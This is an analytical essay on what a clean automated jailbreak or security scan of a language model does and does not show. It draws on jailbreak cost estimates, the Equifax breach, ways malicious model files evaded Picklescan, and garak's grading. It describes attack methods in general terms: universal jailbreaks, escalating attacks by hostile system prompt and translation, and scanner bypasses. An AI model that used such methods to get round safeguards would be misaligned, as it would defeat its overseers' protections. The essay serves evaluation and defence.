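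The cost estimates also show differences between models that a pass threshold might miss. If a set of stored prompts failed against both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, the scan would report the same clean result for each, even though finding a universal jailbreak costs at least 240 times as much for one as for the other. A team can compare these costs with what its likely attackers could spend. Almost anyone can spend $58. A cost of $14,000 would put off most casual attackers, but a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

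A lower limit on cost is still a kind of clean result, and the rule of three applies to it. If each candidate attack costs c dollars to test and n independent candidates all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n. The expected cost of finding a success is c divided by that rate, so it is probably above:

c × n / 3

If a team spends $30,000 on such a search and finds nothing, it can therefore claim that the expected cost of finding a jailbreak is at least $10,000. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and any such limit holds only for attackers who search in the same way. An attacker with a better method may find a jailbreak much sooner.

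FAR.AI has the same reservation about its leaderboard, which it calls "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its headline costs assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A universal jailbreak also has to work on three-quarters of the questions. An attacker who wants the answer to only one doesn't need such a broad method and might spend less.

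The estimates cover the cost of finding a jailbreak, not of using one. If the first attacker spends $14,000 and then posts the prompt on a forum, the next attacker can copy it for almost nothing. A cost estimate can therefore become outdated quickly even if the model hasn't changed, so a team that relies on one also has to watch for newly published attacks and test them on its own target.

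## Incidents in which a clean scan was relied on

In March 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax scanned its network for a newly announced flaw and didn't find it. Two months later, attackers used that flaw to begin stealing personal data on about 148 million people, nearly half the US population.

The flaw was in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications, and it let an outsider run commands on a server. Equifax's affected systems included its online dispute portal, where people challenge mistakes in their credit reports. The dates below come from *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and from an account by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the case against Equifax.

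| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | A US government team publishes a warning about the flaw |
| 9 March | Equifax's security team receives the warning and emails it to more than 400 employees, with instructions to install the fix within 48 hours |
| 10 March | Unknown outsiders scan Equifax's systems and find the flaw on the portal's server; they later get in and confirm that they can run commands |
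| About 15 March | Equifax scans its network and misses the flaw on the portal |
| 13 May | Attackers begin a separate intrusion through the portal and start extracting data |
| 29 July | Equifax notices suspicious traffic |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the portal offline |

The outsiders found the vulnerable server about five days before Equifax's own scan missed it, so the flaw was not especially hard to detect, at least for a scan that covered the right place.

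### Why Equifax's scan missed the portal

GAO reports that the scan did not detect the flaw on the portal, but doesn't explain why. The FTC's complaint says the scan missed it because Equifax had not configured its automatic scanner to check every place that could be using the vulnerable software. The FTC adds that Equifax had no accurate inventory of which systems ran which software. Such a list would have made the flaw easier to find.

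The missing inventory was a separate failure from the scanner's configuration, although the two are connected. A scanner can work perfectly on every system it examines and still miss one that nobody included in the scan. Forgotten systems are also less likely to receive fixes, so the systems missing from a scan may be more likely than average to have the flaw.

According to GAO, the warning email also failed to reach the people who should have installed the fix, because the recipient list was out of date. A Senate subcommittee's 2019 report added that the manager of a developer who knew about the software had received the warning but had not passed it on.

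The email and the scan were meant to back each other up, but both depended on Equifax knowing where it used Struts. Suppose each safeguard fails for 10% of systems. If the failures are independent, both fail for 1%. If both safeguards rely on the same incomplete records, they could fail together for the full 10%. Equifax's actual figures are unknown, but its clean scan would probably have been stronger evidence if the company had drawn up the scan's list of systems independently.

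Equifax also didn't check whether employees had followed the instruction to install the fix. It could have asked the person responsible for each system to confirm that it was either fixed or free of Struts. With a complete list of systems, Equifax could have noticed if the portal's team hadn't answered, even after a clean scan.

Other failures, unrelated to the scan, made the breach worse. An expired digital certificate stopped Equifax's network inspection device from reading encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired about ten months before the breach according to GAO, eight months according to the Senate report, and 19 months according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The attackers also found unencrypted passwords, which let them move from the portal's three databases to 48 unrelated ones. The theft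 lasted about 76 days.

A correct scan would probably have prevented the theft that began in May, because Equifax would have had about eight weeks to install a fix that its own policy required within 48 hours. But the fix might not have removed anyone who had already broken in, so Equifax would also have needed to check for earlier intrusions.

In the Equifax case, the fourth link between "no hits" and "fit to deploy" failed most clearly, because the company's scans did not effectively cover every system it had exposed to the internet. The same could happen to a company that scans only its main chatbot while an older version with weaker filters is still available on a partner's website.

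GAO relied on Equifax's officials and documents and did not independently verify the company's security controls. The FTC's claims are allegations from a lawsuit that Equifax settled for at least $575 million. In its key findings, the House committee put more weight on poor management and outdated systems than on the scanner. Still, GAO and the FTC agree that Equifax ran a scan that missed the flaw.

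### Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, scans uploaded files. Its scanners look for malicious code in the file that stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Unlike model scanners such as garak, they send the model no prompts and don't test its behaviour, so a clean file scan is no evidence that the model resists jailbreaks. A clean garak scan is no evidence that the file is safe either, because malicious code that runs when the file is loaded can take over a team's computer before garak sends its first prompt.

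Many of these files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when somebody opens the file. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that Hugging Face warns developers about this in its documentation and checks files with a tool called Picklescan. Picklescan compares the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones and marks the file as unsafe if it finds a match.

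In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Both contained code that would connect to an attacker's computer and let the attacker control the user's. The files used an unusual type of compression, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the scanner Picklescan missed them.

The pickle files were also damaged partway through, which exposed a second weakness. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but the software that opens a pickle file carries out each instruction as it reads it. If the malicious code comes first, it runs before the software reaches the damage.

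ReversingLabs tested Picklescan on two nearly identical files containing harmless code, one valid and one damaged. Picklescan gave a security warning for the valid file. For the damaged file, it reported an error but didn't detect the dangerous functions, even though opening the file still ran the code. Anyone who counted only security warnings would have classed the damaged file as clean.

The scanner never completed a usable check of the damaged file. A scanner can also fail to recognise an attack because its list of dangerous functions is incomplete. ReversingLabs cites researchers at another security company, Checkmarx, who found functions that could run code but weren't on Picklescan's list.

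ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to identify threats in damaged files. The change could not help users who had already relied on a clean result and downloaded one of the models. They would still have had to find out about the problem and check their own computers.

There is little evidence that the two models harmed anyone. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a serious attempt to imitate a popular model. Their compression also stopped PyTorch, a common library for building AI models, from opening them with its default function. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, mentions no victims. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, which it says flagged both models, so it has a commercial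 reason to stress Picklescan's weaknesses. But Hugging Face's changes to Picklescan support its main technical finding.

### More flaws in the same scanner

Later in 2025, another security company, JFrog, found three more ways to get malicious files past Picklescan. Its report, *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan*, calls Picklescan the most popular tool of its kind and warns that attackers could use the flaws to distribute malicious models on a large scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* reports that all three flaws had a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, which measures how serious an attack could be rather than how many took place.

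One flaw let a malicious file with a misleading name pass the scanner's checks. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), describes such a file as "incorrectly considered safe". GCVE's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) describes another flaw, in which an error in an archive made the scanner stop before it had analysed the contents. As with the damaged files in ReversingLabs' test, an incomplete check left a dangerous file looking safe. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation of both flaws as "poc", which means that a proof of concept existed but does not indicate any actual attacks.

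JFrog disclosed the flaws on 29 June 2025, and a new version of Picklescan fixed them on 9 September, according to a *Hacker News* article reposted by RedGem. For those 72 days, at least one company knew how to get malicious code past the current version of the scanner. A team with clean results from an older version would need to scan the same files again after updating.

The article also warns against relying on a single scanning tool. As with container scanners, a second tool adds little if it misses the same things as the first.

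Another cause the article identifies is that security tools and PyTorch can handle the same file differently. A scanner's verdict may then be correct for the file as the scanner reads it but wrong about what PyTorch will do with it. Storing weights in a format that cannot contain executable code can reduce this risk. ReversingLabs recommends keeping any custom loading code separate from the stored model data so that people can review it.

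### No well-documented case for a language-model application

As of December 2026, there is no well-documented public case of a deployed language-model application that passed an automated scan and then caused harm through a weakness the scan missed. The nearest example is Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which succeeded after an outside firm's test had come out clean. Rehberger, a security researcher, carried out the attack as a demonstration, and no customer is known to have been harmed by it.

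The lack of known cases is weak evidence that clean scans are reliable. If relying on them often led to spectacular failures, at least one case would probably have become public, but less dramatic failures could be common without leaving a public record of the scan.

Companies seldom have to disclose what they tested before an incident. GAO notes that the US has no comprehensive federal law on notifying people of data breaches, although some states require it. These notices are meant to help people protect themselves from identity theft, so a company can explain what data it lost without mentioning earlier scans. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice but exposes no personal data, a data-breach law may not apply.

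News reports usually begin with the chatbot's harmful reply, often in a user's screenshot. The screenshot doesn't show whether the company scanned the chatbot, which attacks the scan tried or whether the company ignored any that succeeded. The company may know, but it has little reason to publish a clean scan report for a product that later failed, particularly if customers might sue.

Even the company may struggle to work out what went wrong. Investigators need the scan's settings, the model's replies, the model version in use at the time, and the attack that eventually worked. If the company kept only the final score, they can't tell whether the detector missed a successful attack or the scanner never tried the right kind of prompt. A hosted model may also have changed since the scan, so repeating the scan may give a different result.

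Investigators had much more evidence at Equifax. The attackers left the electronic logs intact, so the company could reconstruct their commands. The House committee spent 14 months on its inquiry, reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and held transcribed interviews with three former employees. A chatbot's disclosure of one customer's address is unlikely to be investigated as thoroughly.

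### How often clean scans are right

Incident reports can show that a clean result was wrong and sometimes explain why. Investigators rarely examine a scan unless something goes wrong afterwards, so the reports can't show how often clean results are right. Equifax presumably ran many other scans whose clean results were correct, but Congress had no reason to investigate them.

Suppose 1,000 applications receive a clean result, but 100 of them have a serious weakness. Attackers exploit 20 of the weaknesses, and two of those incidents lead to a public report that mentions the scan. Readers see two failures, while 10% of the clean results were wrong. If the same 100 weak applications were among 10,000 with clean results, 1% of the results would be wrong, and readers would still see two failures.

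The number of undetected failures is missing as well. In this example, 80 of the clean results are wrong but have not yet led to an incident. A company can go years without a known breach because its system is secure, because nobody capable has attacked it, or because it hasn't noticed an intrusion. Equifax took about 76 days to notice the theft.

A better estimate would start with a random sample of applications that had passed a scan, including those with no known incidents. Skilled testers would then attack each one with new methods and the same budget. If they broke 30 out of 100, at least 30% of the sample would have been vulnerable to attackers of that skill despite the clean results. The true share could be higher because the testers might miss weaknesses.

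## How clean scans are read in deployment decisions

Whoever approves a deployment usually has the scan report but no figures on how often scan reports are wrong. Most of the evidence on how people interpret such reports comes from software security, particularly from users of static analysers.

### What developers believe about missed flaws

In interviews about static analysers, nearly all of the 20 practitioners said they would rather deal with false alarms than have the tool miss a real flaw. An engineer who works on car sensors didn't mind ten false alarms, because a single missed bug could cost millions. Yet only this engineer described testing several tools before choosing one. Six others chose by popularity, documentation or ease of use.

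The practitioners accepted that no tool finds everything, but they generally expected a tool to find every flaw of the kinds it claims to cover. When interviewers asked one engineer whether this expectation came from evidence, he or she called it a belief and mentioned the tool's user ratings. The engineer said the team doesn't check for missed flaws because nobody reports them.

Most of the practitioners weren't worried about missed flaws, because they expected code reviewers to catch them. That is reasonable if the reviewers search the code independently. If they skip whatever the scanner has passed, the review adds much less protection. The interviews can't show which kind of review is more common, because the practitioners wouldn't know about a flaw that both the tool and the reviewers missed.

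Published research on these tools is mostly about false alarms rather than missed flaws. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers to find out why developers avoid static analysers. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false alarms, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. Missed flaws weren't among the barriers the review discussed.

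These findings are compatible. People can dread missed flaws and still complain only about false alarms, because a false alarm can waste an afternoon, while a missed flaw causes no trouble until somebody finds it. Tool makers respond to complaints, and they can reduce false alarms by reporting fewer possible flaws, which also produces more clean results.

Many developers don't configure their tools. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, found that 59% of users relied on a single tool, 54% didn't configure their tools' rules, and 40% did both. Of the 32 users with less than a year's experience, 26 hadn't configured anything. For many teams, a clean result therefore means one tool with its default rules found nothing.

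Nearly all the respondents came from a paid survey site, where people may exaggerate their experience to qualify. The researchers included invented tools in their screening questions and removed the one in five respondents who claimed to have used them.

### Teams that build and test language-model products

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who work on language-model products. One, a data scientist in content moderation, reported an F1 score to colleagues because it was "the easiest way to have one number". The team could have presented precision and recall separately, but the data scientist thought that wouldn't help people understand. Those colleagues therefore never saw recall, the figure that matters most for a clean result.

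Another participant measured groundedness, which is whether a chatbot's answers follow from the documents it has retrieved. When this participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was to watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. If no score could stop a launch, a clean score can't be the real reason for it, although the company may later cite it as one.

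Of the 19 participants, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. One said that test findings arrived late in development, and the company launched anyway and left the known problems for later.

*Organization Matters* (2025) reports similar pressure in interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, or simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems. Testing often began only after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win, so a clean report from that exercise would have shown little about the system's security.

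Of the 15 red teamers in the study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Managers and customers may trust a clean automated scan more than these testers would, but the study doesn't provide evidence on that.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students. The researchers also invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed to take part.

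None of these three studies examined how managers or buyers interpret a clean model scan, and there seems to be no published experiment on the question. Researchers could easily run one by showing different buyers the same result as "no hits in 300 attempts", as a grade of A, or as "a success rate probably below 1%", and asking each how likely a serious weakness is.

Without such experiments, the documents that accompany the tools are the best guide to the conclusions people might draw.

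### How garak grades a target

For each pair of probe and detector, garak assigns two grades from 1 to 5, one for the pass rate and one for the Z-score, which compares that rate with other models' results. It then keeps the lower grade. The developers set the boundaries between grades based on their own experience with the tool.

garak's *Calibration* explains how the developers choose the reference models for this comparison. They look for recent models in three size ranges, with no more than two from any provider, and prefer models with open weights because these are easier to test. A target that is better than average is therefore better than this group, which may not include the commercial models a buyer is considering.

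The next table uses invented figures to show how the Z-score can differ from the pass rate.

| Reference average | Standard deviation | Target's pass rate | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | 50% | +2 |
| 97% | 2 points | 93% | −2 |
| 100% | garak's minimum | 100% | 0 |

garak describes any Z-score above +1 as "much better than average". The target in the first row would earn that description even though half the attacks on it succeeded. In the second row, the target resisted 93% of attacks but did much worse than its peers.

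The third row shows a clean result on a probe that every reference model also passes. garak sets a minimum standard deviation so it can still calculate a Z-score in such cases. The target gets the best grade for its pass rate but only an average relative grade, so a scan with no hits can score below 5 overall. This makes some sense, because a probe that every model passes doesn't help distinguish a strong target from a weak one.

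Keeping the lower grade also prevents a good relative grade from hiding a poor pass rate in the overall score. Someone who looks only at the Z-scores in the full report is more likely to be confused.

### What the overall score leaves out

To get the overall score, garak takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the top two priority tiers. The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so low grades pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. garak then counts Tier 1 twice as heavily as Tier 2:

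overall score = (2 × Tier 1 mean + Tier 2 mean) / 3

Suppose a scan of one target has ten pairs of probe and detector in Tier 1. Nine get a 5 and one gets a 1, while every pair in Tier 2 gets a 5. The harmonic mean for Tier 1 is 10 / (9/5 + 1), or about 3.6, and the overall score is 4.0. A second target that gets a 4 on everything also scores 4.0. The first target has one severe weakness in a high-priority area and the second has none, but a manager who sees only the overall scores can't tell them apart.

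The score also depends on the number of probes. If Tier 1 had 40 pairs, with 39 grades of 5 and the same single 1, the overall score would be 4.7. The severe weakness lowers the score by a full point in the smaller scan but by only 0.3 in the larger one. A total failure on a lower-tier probe doesn't lower it at all.

The score also omits the number of attempts and the outputs that garak couldn't evaluate. garak's documentation recommends using the score only when someone absolutely has to have a single number. It warns against relying on the score without reading the full report: "Do not do this, do not let other people do this."

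Pass rates for individual probes also have limited meaning. According to garak, a higher pass rate is better, "but that's it", and the rates are not scientifically valid.

### A public scorecard and a pre-deployment test

A buyer can also look up a grade from someone else. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced a public scorecard on behalf of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. At launch, the scorecard gave more than 40 models a letter grade from A to F, and separate grades for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The tests for each model included more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones.

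If all 200 adversarial prompts failed and were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate of similar prompts. But the prompts cover several kinds of failure, so the bound for any one kind would be weaker. The overall grade also includes subjects that have little to do with attacks, such as how much a developer discloses about its training data. The security and safety grades are therefore a better starting point for buyers worried about jailbreaks.

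Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a tool that companies run themselves. The tool uses garak and can test a model alone or with its external filters. A language model writes test prompts in eight categories of harm, and the tool first sends each prompt unchanged. If the target refuses, the tool tries increasingly aggressive methods, including hostile system prompts, translation into Chinese and TAP, until one works or none are left. The main result is the share of prompts that succeeded by any method.

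The tool counts a prompt as unsafe if a single attempt gets the harmful answer, which is stricter than counting individual replies. But the tool can also make a target look safer than it is. If the target returns an HTTP error code, the tool marks the prompt as rejected without running the judge. This may be reasonable, since some filters block requests by returning an error. But an expired password can also cause an error. If that happened at the start of a scan, the tool could report an attack success rate of zero for a target that never answered.

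The judge can also class a reply as an "alternative", which includes partial answers. A prompt counts as unsafe only if the target complied with it, and as safe only if the target refused every attempt. A prompt that got partial answers is neither, so a success rate of 0% doesn't mean the target refused everything. A reader can check whether it did by comparing the number of safe prompts with the total.

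| Tool | What it tests | Main result | What the main result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak's overall score | Any model or application the user connects | 1.0 to 5.0 | Which probes failed and how many attempts there were |
| RiskRubric, from Sima | Models | A to F | The buyer's own instructions, filters and tools |
| Red Hat's assessment | A model, with or without filters | Share of prompts that succeeded | Partial answers, and errors counted as refusals |

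Red Hat offers its assessment as a preview and advises against using it in production. Users can add their own categories. Red Hat gives the example of a bank that wants to test for investment advice and questions about its executives' pay, which a general scan would miss.

### Pass thresholds in build pipelines

Many companies run scanners in a build pipeline, an automatic series of checks on new code before its release. In a survey by Bennett and colleagues, 62% of static-analyser users did so. The figure was 73% in companies with at least 250 employees and 41% in those with fewer than 50. A pipeline can automatically block a change if the scan result breaks a limit the team has set. Bennett and colleagues didn't ask what those limits were, and there seems to be no comparable survey of model scanners.

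A team using a model scanner may have to set two thresholds. One determines whether a single reply counts as a hit, and it defaults to 0.5 in both garak and Red Hat's tool. The other determines how many hits the whole scan can have before the build fails. A manager who sees "threshold: 0.5" in a configuration file could easily misread this as meaning that the target passes if it resists half the attacks.

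Suppose a team lets a build pass if no more than 5% of replies are hits. A scan of 300 replies can then pass with 15 hits. If the scanner collects five replies per prompt, those hits could come from three prompts that worked every time. Anyone with one of those prompts would have a dependable jailbreak for an application that passed its scan.

A limit of zero hits avoids this problem, but people can get around the limit by rerunning failed scans. If a weakness works about once in 840 attempts, a scan of 300 independent attempts will find it 30% of the time. A team that reruns each failed scan, up to a total of three scans, will get a clean result 97% of the time. Developers often rerun a failed build because they suspect a temporary fault, but a hit in a model scan is real evidence of a weakness, and a clean second scan doesn't cancel it.

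Requiring a clean scan also gives developers a reason to work on passing it instead of improving security. One of the 20 practitioners interviewed about static analysers recalled working late into the night to get past the tool's checks, because the security team wouldn't approve the release otherwise.

### Common misreadings

Readers of a scan report can take "safe" to mean that a weakness is absent when the scan only failed to trigger it. Red Hat's tool labels a prompt safe if the target refused it under every method, but by default it collects only two replies per prompt. A prompt that works one time in ten without modification would fail on both tries 81% of the time. The other methods give the tool more chances to get an answer, but they test different attacks.

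The list of forbidden outputs can limit a scan just as much. *Organization Matters* describes an expert who wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. If it repeated none, it could still have expressed the same ideas in other words.

People can also assume that a scan has covered every category it lists. By default, Red Hat's tool makes 30 variations of each category's description, which should give about 30 prompts. If all 30 fail and are independent, the attack success rate for that category could still be as high as 9.5%. Category names can also mislead. "Security and malware" covers requests for help breaking into computers or writing malicious code. A buyer might think a pass there means the application itself is secure, but the category doesn't cover attempts to steal the application's own customer records.

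Categories also don't show how the attacks work. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 had focused on single-message attacks. A scan that uses only these attacks can list a dozen kinds of harm without testing any of them in a longer conversation.

A product with a good relative grade can be mistaken for a safe one, and some companies aim only for a relative standard. *Organization Matters* quotes an engineer at an e-commerce company who said the company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out. If many companies did the same, the average would be low, and a product could beat it without being safe.

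A model's grade doesn't automatically apply to an application built on it. Sima offers the RiskRubric grades to help people approve models without running their own tests. The grades are useful for narrowing down a list of models, but a company that gives an A-graded model access to its customers' email creates risks that the graders had no way to test. Added filters can also make the application safer than the model alone. A participant in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues made the related point that general benchmarks capture only a small part of what a model might do in a particular product.

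Finally, people may treat an old result as current. RiskRubric updates its grades monthly, and companies can download a report card as evidence for an audit. The downloaded copy stays the same when the grade changes, so an auditor could accept an A that the website no longer shows. Wadhams and colleagues note that updating a static analyser can also change its results drastically, so a team has to record the scanner version as well as the date.

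### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Official guidance on automated testing deals mainly with benchmarks that measure what a model can do. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a January 2026 draft guide to choosing and running benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff but also hopes to help people who buy AI systems. NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

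NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or fail to measure uncertainty properly. A clean scan with a confidence interval from 0% to 0% fails to measure uncertainty properly.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, joint guidance from ten governments' testing bodies. It explicitly excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't directly address what a clean scan means, but several of its recommendations still apply. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start and state what they have left out. They should also check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample,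 and make the test conditions as close to real use as they can.

It warns that when a prompt works poorly on a model, evaluators learn little about what the model could do with a better one. They therefore have to try different prompts before they conclude that a model can't do a task. Similarly, the failure of a set of stored jailbreaks is weak evidence that nobody can jailbreak a model, just as failure on one standard set of prompts is weak evidence that a model can't do chemistry.

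According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means the results also hold under real-world conditions. For a clean scan, that would require evidence that the scanner's attacks resemble those the model will face. But the code is for companies that provide general-purpose models, so a business that builds a chatbot on one may never have to meet this standard for its own scans.

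A scan report could include most of this information in a few lines. For example, it could say that 300 attempts from ten templates produced no hits, that the judge caught 12 of 20 known successful attacks, and that the team scanned the production version, with its filters on, on 3 November. A reader could then see that the result depends on ten attack ideas and a judge that probably misses many successful attacks.

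### The case for simple scores

Simple scores have advantages, and many teams would otherwise do no systematic testing. A grade based on 200 attack prompts is limited evidence, but it is probably better than a guess. Twelve of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with informal "vibe checks", trying the product and forming an impression, and one said that some teams launch without any evaluation. Sima describes engineers waiting for approval while security staff decide by guesswork.

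NIST says automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. A small company that can't hire skilled attackers for every release can still run a scanner overnight. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also sees value in automated tests as a baseline or an initial screen, alongside periodic human checks.

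Standard scores also let buyers compare products. If each vendor chooses its own attacks and definition of success, a buyer can't tell whether a lower attack success rate reflects a stronger model or an easier test. Running the same tests on 40 models removes that source of error, though others remain.

A score is also easier to enforce than a general promise to test carefully. A customer can write a maximum attack success rate into a contract, and a build pipeline can check it automatically before every release. The team that couldn't say what it would do about a groundedness score of 0.5 might have benefited from agreeing on a limit in advance.

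These advantages are greatest when companies use scores to reject products. A hit that someone has confirmed by reading the reply shows a real weakness, even if the scan's coverage was incomplete. A company choosing among 40 models could use a public scorecard to drop those with poor security grades, then spend the money it saved on testing its own application with the two or three that remain.
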